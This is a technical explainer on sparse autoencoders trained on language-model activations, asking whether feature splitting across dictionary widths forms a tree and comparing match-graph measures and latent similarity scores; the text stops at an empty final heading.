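# Does Feature Splitting Across Sparse Autoencoder Widths Form a Tree?

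## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary width and feature splitting

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to describe the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list called the dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, consists of a rule for when it is active and the direction it then adds to the sum. People can often say in a few words what a latent responds to, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or the Golden Gate Bridge.

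A dictionary's width is its number of latents, and whoever trains the SAE chooses it. A dictionary of 512 latents may have one latent for some kind of text, while a dictionary of 4,096 has three that each cover part of it. Researchers call this feature splitting. Across several widths, it looks like a branching tree, with broad latents near the root and narrow ones at the tips. It is less clear whether the dictionaries are really related in this way, because some narrow latents seem to descend from two broad ones and others from none.

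### Activations, encoder and decoder

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers for every token. These numbers, the model's activations, are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because single neurons mostly lack a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, with the directions overlapping a little. The overlap causes limited interference as long as only a few features are present at once.

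An SAE tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and a learned bias, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The latent is active on $x$ when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The decoder then adds up the contributions of the active latents:

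$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $m$ is the width, $c$ is a learned offset, and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. Decoder directions lie in the same space as the activations, so we can directly compare two dictionaries of different widths trained on the same activations by measuring the angle between any decoder direction in one and any in the other.

Training looks for weights that make a loss small. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this one:

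$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2 \Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them. The second is the sparsity penalty, which the coefficient $\lambda$ weights relative to the error. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. Bricken and colleagues instead prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one.

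The usual goal is a low L0, the average number of latents active on one input. The penalty above penalizes the size of the activations instead, because a count gives training no gradient to follow. It also pulls activations below the values that would reconstruct best. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the designs that try to avoid this. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input, BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number over a batch, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. In all of them L0 is much smaller than the width. Templeton and colleagues report fewer than 300 active latents per token in dictionaries of a million or more.

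### Why width is a free choice

The loss does not determine the dictionary width $m$. Shi and colleagues describe width as a hyperparameter, distinct from the unknown number of features in the model. Training can use extra latents in different ways, and three idealised cases cover most of what follows.

Suppose the model has two related features that never occur together, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) A single latent pointing halfway between them can represent both, but it misses a tenth of each feature's squared length. Two latents, one per feature, remove this error and leave only the shrinkage that the penalty causes. L0 stays the same because only one of the two is active at a time.

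*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a different kind of gain, in which a wider dictionary has a lower loss without containing any information that the narrower one lacked. A network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can assign one to each colour and one to each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary of nine can assign one to each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and of unit length, the penalty for a blue square is $2\lambda$ with six latents. With nine, it is about $1.41\lambda$, because the single latent has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal. A negative bias in the encoder keeps that latent inactive on blue circles and red squares. Both dictionaries reconstruct the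 input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty.

Extra latents can also represent a feature missing from the narrower dictionary. Reconstruction error then drops on inputs where the feature is present, and L0 rises slightly because one more latent is active on those inputs.

Real dictionaries mix these cases, and their overall error and L0 reflect the mixture. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with the same sparsity coefficient. Mean squared error fell from 2.72 at width 768 to 1.14 at width 98,304. L0 rose from 35 to about 44 at width 12,288, then hardly changed. The gain from the added width was therefore lower error. In a TopK SAE, any gain must take this form because $k$ fixes the number of active latents in advance.

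Widening the dictionary brings diminishing returns, but the error keeps falling, so it does not identify one width as the right one. In the GPT-2 series, the first doubling reduced the error by 0.50 and the last by 0.07. The survey by Shi and colleagues describes fits in which the error follows a power law in width plus a constant whose origin is unresolved. A lower loss also does not show that the added latents correspond to anything in the model. The survey recounts a construction by Makelov and co-authors in which the data come from exactly two sources, each a round cloud of points in a 100-dimensional space. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined error and penalty on these data than the best dictionary of two, for most of the penalty weights tested.

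In practice, the training budget limits dictionary width. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and used scaling laws to decide how to divide computing power between more latents and more training steps. This procedure finds a good width for a given budget rather than for a given model. Nominal width also overstates how many latents a dictionary actually uses. In the 34-million-latent SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest SAE.

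### The first observations

The AI company Anthropic published both of the early studies on its Transformer Circuits site. In the first, from October 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer. They trained SAEs on the activations of 512 neurons, using eight billion activation vectors. Six of their dictionaries have the same sparsity coefficient and range in width from 512 to 131,072.

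Their best-known case concerns base64, a way of writing binary data as text with letters, digits and two symbols. The 512-latent dictionary has one latent for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, which together seem to cover the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart because one responds more to letters and the other to digits. The digit latent is useful for prediction because the model's tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token with a lone digit suggests that the next token will not be a digit. The latent's effect on the model's predictions matches this. The third latent looked arbitrary until the team noticed that it responded strongly to the string "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. All of its strongest examples contain base64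 that decodes to ordinary ASCII text, while none of the other two latents' strongest examples do. This is fairly good evidence that at least some splits follow distinctions the model makes, because nobody was looking for this one.

Many latents in narrow dictionaries fire on every occurrence of a single token, such as a capital P at the start of a word. This was puzzling because it seems a waste of the model's capacity. Splitting explained it, as the team found many P latents in wider dictionaries, each for a different context and with different effects on the prediction.

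Bricken and colleagues looked for such groups in the geometry by pooling the decoder directions from widths 512, 4,096 and 16,384. They plotted these directions in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbours close together. Latents for base64 formed a tight cluster whichever dictionary they came from, and so did latents for Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues explain that related latents push the model's next-token prediction in similar ways, which requires similar directions.

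From this they conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover some idealised set of features, many of them in groups with nearly the same direction, and that a narrower dictionary represents the same set with fewer and less specific latents. If so, the "correct" number of latents matters less than one might think, and a small dictionary can serve as a summary of a large one.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues also found splitting in a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in the 1-million-latent dictionary becomes two latents at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. But in the same neighbourhood of decoder directions, the two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart at 1 million, where even the nearest latents seemed unrelated to earthquakes.

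They studied such gaps more systematically using chemical elements. For each element, they ran a prompt naming it through the model, took the five most active latents on the last token, had a language model describe them, and asked a human rater whether any description singled out that element. Elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, but rare ones did not. Wider dictionaries had latents for rarer elements. The same pattern held for cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require roughly a billion live latents. The model could list all the London boroughs when asked, but even the widest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

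A dictionary without a latent for a particular concept can still represent it through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City.

### From splitting to a tree

The base64 and San Francisco cases look like family trees, in which one latent splits into two or three and then into a dozen. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give an illustrative example that also fits this pattern, in which a "math" latent splits into "algebra" and "geometry". They also give a real case, in which one latent fires on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". They do not regard splitting as a fault, since either level of detail may be the useful one.

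However, Bricken and colleagues, who introduced the term, had already called the structure "more complex than a tree". They traced three latents for technical writing from the 512-latent dictionary into wider ones, linking latents that fire in similar patterns on the same tokens. Some latents split into more specific ones. For example, a general latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, has a narrower relative for machine learning that favours "dataset" and "classifier". But other latents merged between one width and the next. The paper gives no count of these merges, and the link threshold was chosen partly to keep the diagram readable. The San Francisco example comes from a neighbourhood chosen because it contains the Golden Gate Bridge latent, so neither example shows how common splitting or merging is.

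Testing whether feature splitting forms a tree requires counting links between latents in SAEs of different widths. A match graph represents these links for a narrower and a wider SAE trained on the same activations. It joins a latent in one SAE to a latent in the other whenever the two pass a similarity test. In each link, the narrower SAE's latent is the parent and the wider SAE's latent is the child.

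A split is a parent with two or more children, as with base64. A shared child has two or more parents. The blue-square latent would be a shared child of "blue" and "square", as would a New York City latent that appeared in a wider dictionary to represent what two broader latents had represented before. An unmatched latent is one in the wider SAE with no parent, like the earthquake latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. A tree can contain splits but not shared children, and unmatched latents mean that the narrower dictionary lacks roots for part of the wider one. Any of the three can also be a by-product of training, for instance through absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent activates instead.

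If splits dominate, a reader can start from a few hundred broad latents and work down to the fine ones, each of which has a single place in the hierarchy. If shared children and unmatched latents are common, a reader who works down this way will reach some latents from several broad ones and miss others. It would also be hard to call any one width correct, because dictionaries of different widths would differ in what they contain as well as in how finely they divide it. Leask and colleagues therefore advise choosing the width to suit the task.

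## What would make the relation a tree

The family-tree picture combines several claims, and some can hold while others fail. For example, every narrow latent may have a broad ancestor even though two broad latents share a narrow one. A pair of dictionaries can also look perfectly tree-like just because most latents in the wider one match nothing in the other. The test therefore needs to separate these conditions and measure each one separately.

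### The layered match graph

With more than two SAEs, the match graph has one layer per SAE, ordered by width, and each node in a layer is a latent of that SAE. Edges join parents only to children in the next layer. Which edges exist depends on the score and cutoff, but the definitions below apply to any choice of these.

Graphs of this kind are already used in clustering. In *Clustering trees*, Zappia and Oshlack (2018) sort the same samples into more and more clusters, then link clusters from neighbouring resolutions if they share samples.

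The layered graph is a forest exactly when no child has two parents. By definition, each node in a forest has at most one parent, so only the converse needs proof. Suppose no child has two parents but the graph contains a loop. Pick a node on the loop in the widest layer the loop reaches. Edges join only successive layers, so both of the node's neighbours on the loop lie in the next narrower layer. Both are then its parents, which contradicts the assumption.

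A forest can be treated as a tree for this purpose, because adding one imaginary root above its separate roots connects them. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adds such a root to an SAE that has a tree built into its own dictionary.

### Four separate claims

People who describe feature splitting as a tree may mean any of these:

1. Each child has at most one parent.
2. Each child has at least one parent.
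3. A child is active only on inputs where its parent is active.
4. Matching a narrow SAE directly to a much wider one finds the same ancestors as matching through the width between them.

The measure for "at most one parent" is the share of matched latents that have several. If $p(c)$ is the number of parents of child $c$, this is

$$\frac{|\{c : p(c) \ge 2\}|}{|\{c : p(c) \ge 1\}|}$$

The denominator leaves out unmatched latents because including them would make a wide dictionary with many new latents seem more tree-like than it is. A high value rules out a tree but not a hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept hierarchy as a directed acyclic graph, whose one-way edges never lead from a concept back to itself, so that a concept can fall under several more general ones. *When Trees Are Not Enough*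 (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a child needs several parents to explain it, assigning it only one distorts its meaning.

For "at least one parent", the measure is the unmatched share, the fraction of the wider SAE's latents with $p(c) = 0$. It makes sense to count only live latents, because a latent that never fires describes nothing in the activations. The two shares need to be reported together because a stricter cutoff removes edges, which tends to turn shared children into single-parent ones and single-parent ones into unmatched ones. A cutoff strict enough to remove every edge would produce a forest, but every child in it would be unmatched.

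The claim about where latents fire does not follow from the shape of the graph, particularly if the graph comes from decoder directions alone. Its measure is activation coverage, the share of the child's active inputs on which the parent is active too:

$$\mathrm{cov}(p, c) = \frac{|\{x : f_p(x) > 0 \text{ and } f_c(x) > 0\}|}{|\{x : f_c(x) > 0\}|}$$

In a strict hierarchy, the measure equals 1 on every edge. It is rightly asymmetric, because a "math" latent can be active on many inputs where an "algebra" latent is not.

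However, high coverage is weak evidence that one latent is the parent of another. Cao and colleagues give two counterexamples, each from within a single dictionary. One latent fires on 20% of their test tokens and has no meaning they could find, yet it has perfect coverage of most of the sparser latents they could interpret. Another fires mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but has perfect coverage of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it is also weakly active on those words. They conclude that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation. Even "necessary" is a little strong for trained SAEs, since absorption can stop a parent from firing on exactly the inputs where its child fires.

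A child with several parents can be checked one edge at a time or against all its parents at once. Shen and colleagues require all of a child's parents to be active together on most of its inputs. This is stricter than checking each edge, because two parents that each cover 90% of a child's inputs may both be active on only 80% of them.

The claim about ancestry needs three widths. For a latent $c$ in the widest SAE, let $D(c)$ be its parents in the narrowest SAE under direct matching. Let $S(c)$ be the ancestors found there by going first to its parents in the middle SAE and then to theirs. A simple measure of agreement is the overlap

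$$J(c) = \frac{|D(c) \cap S(c)|}{|D(c) \cup S(c)|}$$

averaged over the latents that have an ancestor by at least one route. It is 1 when the two routes always agree.

In ordinary clustering, this condition adds nothing if every fine cluster lies inside one medium cluster and every medium cluster lies inside one coarse cluster, because every fine cluster then lies inside one coarse cluster too. *Analysing Multiscale Clusterings with Persistent Homology* (Schindler and Barahona, 2023) shows that when clusters don't nest this way, a graph of neighbouring levels can miss conflicts that involve three or more levels.

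Matches between latents at successive SAE widths do not guarantee a match across several widths. A cosine similarity of 0.7, the cutoff that Leask and colleagues use for GPT-2, corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two such steps can add up to 91 degrees, so a latent may have a "grandparent" that points in an unrelated direction. Conversely, if the middle SAE lacks a latent that both the narrower and the wider one have, direct matching finds an ancestor that stepwise matching misses.

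### Measuring the distance from a forest

The share of children with several parents gives no idea of how tangled the graph is. One way to measure this is to count edges. A forest of $k$ trees on $N$ nodes has exactly $N - k$ edges, and therefore at most $N - 1$. If the graph has $E$ edges, its excess is

$$E - (N - 1)$$

If the excess is positive, the graph contains loops, so some children have more than one parent. The graph that Grandien and colleagues extracted from an ordinary TopK SAE trained on image embeddings has on average 2,120 nodes and 3,011 edges, an excess of 892.

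A zero or negative excess proves much less. Two parents with one shared child make three nodes and two edges, which gives an excess of zero. A graph like this, which has no loops but may have several parents per node, is called a polytree. Unmatched latents also lower the excess, because each adds a node but no edge, so a large group of them can hide many shared children. The number of edges minus the number of matched children avoids both problems, because it equals the number of edge deletions needed to leave each matched child with one parent.

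Edge counts treat a strong link and a barely passing one alike. The best parent's share corrects for this. If $s(p,c)$ is the similarity score on an edge, then

$$\mathrm{share}(c) = \frac{\max_p s(p,c)}{\sum_p s(p,c)}$$

where both the maximum and the sum run over the parents of $c$. It is 1 for a child with one parent and 0.5 for a child with two equally similar parents. A value of 0.9 describes a child with one main parent and some weak extra links, which is close to the tree picture.

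Zappia and Oshlack use a similar quantity, the in-proportion, which is the fraction of a cluster's samples that come from a given parent cluster. In simulations, they forced up to eight clusters on random noise and on data with a single true cluster. New clusters formed out of several old ones, and many edges had low in-proportions. A low share can therefore mean that the finer groups are arbitrary, but it can also mean that the data have two sets of categories that cut across each other, as in the next example. Similarity scores between latents also don't divide up a fixed total, as in-proportions do when each sample belongs to one cluster at a given resolution, so two near-copies of the same parent can give a share of about 0.5 as well.

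### Colours and shapes

The relation is not a tree in Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes. Each of the nine combinations in the wide SAE has two parents among the narrow SAE's six latents, one for its colour and one for its shape. The graph therefore has 15 nodes and 18 edges, while a forest on 15 nodes has at most 14 edges.

Deleting the nine edges that come from shapes leaves a forest in which each colour splits into three coloured shapes, while deleting the nine edges that come from colours instead leaves a forest in which each shape splits into three coloured shapes.

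| | All edges | Colour edges only | Shape edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Excess over 14 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Children with two parents | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Unmatched children | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation coverage on each edge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best parent's share | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow latents without children | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Only the last row still shows evidence of the deletion, and a diagram without childless latents would remove that evidence too. Someone who saw only the colour forest would have good reason to think that the model sorts objects by colour first.

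The excess of 4 understates how many edges must be deleted to give every child a single parent. Deleting four well-chosen edges removes every loop, but it leaves 14 edges for nine children, so five of them still have two parents. Giving each child a single parent means deleting nine edges, and all $2^9 = 512$ ways of doing so produce a forest. The activations can't be used to choose among these forests, because a blue square's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with both blue and square.

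A small imbalance breaks the tie. If the colour part of each combination is 10% longer than the shape part, the similarities become 0.74 for the colour and 0.67 for the shape. Keeping only each child's best parent, as *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does to simplify its diagrams, then produces the colour forest every time. A cutoff of 0.7 produces the same forest, even if nobody set out to remove second parents. A drawn tree is therefore poor evidence that the relation is a tree, unless it is reported with the number of discarded edges and the scores of the runner-up parents.

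No tree of the nine combinations can have both a single branch for "blue" and a single branch for "square". Chakerian and Holmes (2010), in *Computational Tools for Evaluating Phylogenetic and Hierarchical Clustering Trees*, explain that each edge of a tree divides the tips into two groups, and that two such divisions fit in the same tree only if at least one of the four overlaps between their groups is empty. Here the divisions are blue against not blue and square against not square. There are blue squares, blue circles, red squares and red circles, so none of the overlaps is empty. A tree can sort by colour and then by shape within each colour, but the squares are then spread across a separate branch for each colour.

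The same example also shows why the ancestry condition is separate. Suppose the objects come in two sizes, which neither SAE represents, and a third SAE has 18 latents such as "large blue square". If the directions for colour, shape and size are at right angles, this latent has a similarity of 0.82 with "blue square" and 0.58 with "blue" and "square". At a cutoff of 0.7, the step from nine latents to 18 is a perfect forest. But stepwise matching gives the new latent two ancestors among the original six and direct matching gives it none, so the agreement between the two methods is zero.

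It is debatable whether "blue square" should count as a child. Shen and colleagues score a set of parents by how well their summed contributions reproduce the child's own contribution. Blue and square each score 0.5 alone and 1 together. But Shen and colleagues also require a child to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. "Blue square" adds nothing to blue and square, so it would count as redundant. They apply these criteria within one dictionary. When the test compares dictionaries of different widths, redundant latents are part of what it is meant to detect, so the match graph keeps them.

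### Testing distances instead of edges

Two older methods avoid the match graph and ask whether the distances among a set of points could be distances along the branches of a tree. The four-point condition, due to Peter Buneman, takes any four points $u, v, w, x$ and computes three sums:

$$d(u,v) + d(w,x), \qquad d(u,w) + d(v,x), \qquad d(u,x) + d(v,w)$$

In a tree, the two largest sums are equal. *Metric Testing* (2026) restates the classical theorem that if every set of four points meets this condition, all the points together fit in a tree with positive branch lengths.

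The coloured shapes fail the four-point condition. With decoder directions of unit length, combinations that share a colour or a shape are 1 apart, and combinations that share neither are about 1.41 apart. The directions for blue circle, blue square, red circle and red square are therefore the corners of a square, and the three ways of splitting them into two pairs give total distances of 2, 2 and 2.83.

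Real data never pass the test exactly, so Chakerian and Holmes measure the largest gap between the two biggest sums and divide it by the largest distance in the set. In their simulations, this ratio was about 0.07 for points generated from a tree and 0.41 to 0.51 for random points. For the coloured shapes it is 0.59, the highest value that straight-line distances allow.

Passing the condition is less informative than failing it. *On minimum spanning tree-like metric spaces* (2015) notes that equidistant points satisfy it because they fit on a star with one extra point at the centre. The six original colour and shape latents are equidistant because their directions are all at right angles, so they pass perfectly without any hierarchy among them. This matters for large dictionaries, where many latents are unrelated and have nearly perpendicular directions.

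Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, apply the four-point test to token activations in ten open-weight models and warn that a low value does not prove that a model stores a tree. The size of their values is also hard to interpret. Because their formula halves the gap, straight-line distances cannot give a value above about 0.29, but the medians they report run from 0.31 to nearly 1.

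The cophenetic correlation measures how well a particular tree fits the distances between points. A clustering method builds the tree, called a dendrogram, by joining the most similar points first and recording the height of each join. The tree distance between two points is the height at which they first join the same branch. The score is the Pearson correlation between these heights and the original distances over all pairs, and it is 1 when they match up to scale. *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy with Fast Optimal Transport* (2024) uses the same correlation as a training term to make the distances between classes follow a known hierarchy.

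For the nine coloured shapes, a dendrogram that groups by colour and one that groups by shape each have a cophenetic correlation of 0.58. By this measure, both trees fit poorly and neither fits better than the other.

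## Matching latents between two dictionaries

Every count in the test depends on which latents the match graph joins. These edges depend on both the score used to measure how similar two latents are and the rule that turns scores into edges. For the coloured shapes, common choices of score and rule give graphs with 18, 9, 6 or 0 edges.

### Comparing decoder directions

The simplest score is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions:

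$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(p,c) = \frac{d_p \cdot d_c}{\lVert d_p \rVert \, \lVert d_c \rVert}$$

Comparing decoder directions requires only the two decoder matrices and no text. For GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, computing every score takes about 0.9 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second. Bussmann and Leask chose this method partly for that reason in their July 2024 forum post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. They follow the researcher Neel Nanda in comparing decoders rather than encoders. Training shapes the encoder weights partly to reduce interference from other features, while the decoder direction determines what a latent contributes once it is active.

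An older measure uses the same cosine to score a whole dictionary. It finds each latent's highest cosine with any latent in a reference dictionary, then averages these values. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) explains that the reference was originally a known set of true features. Researchers have no such set for language models, so they commonly use a larger learned dictionary instead. That would be a poor test for a tree, because it assumes that the wider dictionary is more correct.

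The main weakness of decoder cosine is that it does not reflect when the latents fire. The resulting edges also depend heavily on the rule used to convert cosines into edges.

### Turning scores into edges

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces splitting by linking each latent in the wider SAE to its nearest neighbour in the narrower one. This gives every wide latent exactly one parent, so the graph is a forest with no unmatched wide latents, whatever the dictionaries contain. However, the paper reports that some wide latents have little in common with their nearest neighbour, either in meaning or in when they fire. Linking each narrow latent to its nearest wide one instead would rule out splits, because each narrow latent would have only one match.

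Another rule is one-to-one assignment, in which the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity that uses no latent twice. This suits SAEs of equal width that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied it to all 36 pairs among nine such SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one of the nine. For comparisons of this kind, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching select almost the same latents, with an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1.

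Between SAEs of different widths, however, one-to-one assignment cannot show one latent splitting into several, or several latents sharing a child. It also leaves latents in the wider SAE unmatched simply because the narrower SAE has fewer latents. Between the GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 98,304 latents, at least 97,536 latents, or 99% of the wider dictionary, would have no parent.

A cutoff rule matches every pair of latents whose score is high enough, so it allows splits, shared children and unmatched latents. Leask and colleagues use this rule with a cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

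For the coloured shapes, a cutoff of 0.7 keeps all 18 edges and nearest-neighbour matching keeps nine. One-to-one assignment keeps six and leaves three combinations unmatched.

### How a cutoff limits the number of parents

A cutoff on decoder cosine also puts a ceiling on how many parents a child can have. Suppose the possible parents have perpendicular directions $p_1, \dots, p_k$ and that these and the child's direction $d$ all have length one. Each cosine is then the length of the child's component along one parent. By Pythagoras, the squares of these components cannot add up to more than the child's own squared length:

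$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (d \cdot p_i)^2 \le 1$$

If all $k$ parents pass a cutoff $\tau$, the sum is at least $k\tau^2$, so

$$k \le \frac{1}{\tau^2}$$

At a cutoff of 0.7, the bound is 2.04, so a child can have at most two perpendicular parents. At 0.4, it is 6.25, which allows six. At 0.71, it is 1.98, which allows only one, so raising the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.71 would remove every shared child with perpendicular parents. There is no other reason to prefer either 0.7 or 0.71, and Bussmann and Leask call their own cutoff of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary.

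A child that blends $k$ perpendicular parents equally has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each. For two parents this is 0.707, just above a cutoff of 0.7. For three it is 0.577, so the child counts as unmatched even though the narrower dictionary contains every direction it combines. High cutoffs therefore make some children with several parents look like new latents.

Even two-parent blends rarely pass a cosine threshold of 0.7. If the child's cosine with one parent is 0.7, its cosine with the other can be at most $\sqrt{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.714$, so one parent's contribution can exceed the other's by only 2%. In an equal blend, a third component that neither parent has can be at most about a fifth as long as either parent's contribution.

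| Cutoff | Most perpendicular parents | Largest ratio between two parents' contributions | Average cosine between parents that removes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 11 | 3.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 2.29 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1.73 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 1.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.71 | 1 | – | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 1 | – | 0.64 |

The last column concerns parents that are not perpendicular. If $r$ is the average cosine between pairs of parents, their sum has squared length $k + k(k-1)r$. The child's cosines with the $k$ parents add up to at most the length of that sum, so the smallest of them is at most

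$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}}$$

When $r$ is below $\tau^2$, this limits the number of parents to $(1-r)/(\tau^2-r)$. At a cutoff of 0.7, an average cosine of 0.3 between parents allows three parents, and 0.4 allows six. At 0.49 or above, there is no limit. An equal blend of three parents fails the cutoff if they are perpendicular but passes once their average cosine reaches about 0.24.

Real dictionaries depart from the reasonable starting assumption that parents are perpendicular. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* finds that high cosines are slightly more common among the decoder directions of SAEs trained on all layers of a model at once than among random vectors. Parents with a high cosine between them are more likely to share children at a high cutoff, so a count of shared children at 0.7 mostly describes groups of related parents.

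These shared children are ambiguous too, because a child can match two parents without combining them. If two parents have a cosine similarity of 0.75 with each other, a child identical to one of them matches both at a threshold of 0.7. The cosine similarity between the parents helps to distinguish this case from a child that combines both, so it should be reported with any count of shared children.

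### Comparing when latents fire

Scores based on activations compare how two latents respond to the same text. The activation cosine treats each latent's activations over a large sample as one long vector. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define it as

$$\rho(p,c) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_p f_c]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_p^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_c^2]}}$$

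Activation correlation (Pearson) differs from activation cosine in that it first subtracts each latent's average activation. This matters for latents that fire often. For example, two unrelated latents that each fire on a quarter of tokens, always with the same strength, have an activation cosine of 0.25 but a correlation of zero. Both measures take more compute than decoder cosine, mainly because they require running the language model and both encoders on a sample of text, and their results depend on the text sampled.

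This score has the opposite bias to decoder cosine, and the model of a split by Suvorikova and colleagues shows why. A parent has activation $z$. The wider SAE replaces it with $v$ children that have the same decoder direction and divide its inputs among them, so that each child equals $z$ on its own inputs and zero elsewhere. Let $m$ be the parent's energy, meaning its average squared activation, and $m_i$ the part of it that falls on child $i$'s inputs. Then $\mathbb{E}[f_p f_c]$ and $\mathbb{E}[f_c^2]$ both equal $m_i$, and

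$$\rho(p, c_i) = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

If a parent splits into $v$ equal children, each child scores $1/\sqrt{v}$, which is 0.707 for two children and 0.577 for three. A perfect three-way split therefore leaves no edges at a cutoff of 0.7. The parent seems to have no children and the children seem to be new, even though decoder cosine and activation coverage are both 1 for every pair. If the eleven San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were an equal split of one parent, each would score only 0.30.

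The algebra for activation cosine is the same as for decoder directions. Children that never fire together have perpendicular activation vectors, so their squared cosines with the parent add up to at most one, and a cutoff of 0.7 allows at most two such children per parent. With a high cutoff, activation cosine therefore undercounts splits, while decoder cosine undercounts shared children.

Masked cosine avoids the second problem by looking only at inputs where one of the latents is active. If $A_c$ is the set of inputs where the child fires, the directed version is

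$$\mathrm{mcos}(p,c) = \frac{\sum_{x \in A_c} f_p(x) f_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x \in A_c} f_p(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{x \in A_c} f_c(x)^2}}$$

The activation cosine equals this score multiplied by the square root of the share of the parent's energy that falls on $A_c$. Masking removes that factor, so every child in a perfect split scores 1. The earliest diagrams of feature splitting used an undirected version, which computes the score once on each latent's active inputs and keeps the larger value. Because this gives the same number whichever latent is broader, the directed version is better suited to a test for parents.

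Masking inflates the scores of latents that fire almost everywhere. Suppose such a latent and an unrelated child vary independently on the child's inputs, each with a standard deviation of half its mean. Their masked cosine is then $1/1.25 = 0.8$, because both vectors contain only positive numbers of roughly similar size. A scaled version multiplies the score by the ratio of the child's largest activation to the parent's. This screens out children that only ever fire weakly, but a strong child can still score highly with an unrelated parent.

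Activation coverage also gives every child in a perfect split a score of 1, but it has the same problem with latents that fire almost everywhere.

The table compares the scores on two idealised cases. For the coloured shapes, it assumes that all nine combinations are equally common.

| Score | Needs text | Parent and one child of an equal three-way split | "Blue" and "blue square" |
|---|---|---|---|
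| Decoder cosine | No | 1 | 0.71 |
| Activation cosine | Yes | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Directed masked cosine | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Activation coverage | Yes | 1 | 1 |

### When the scores disagree

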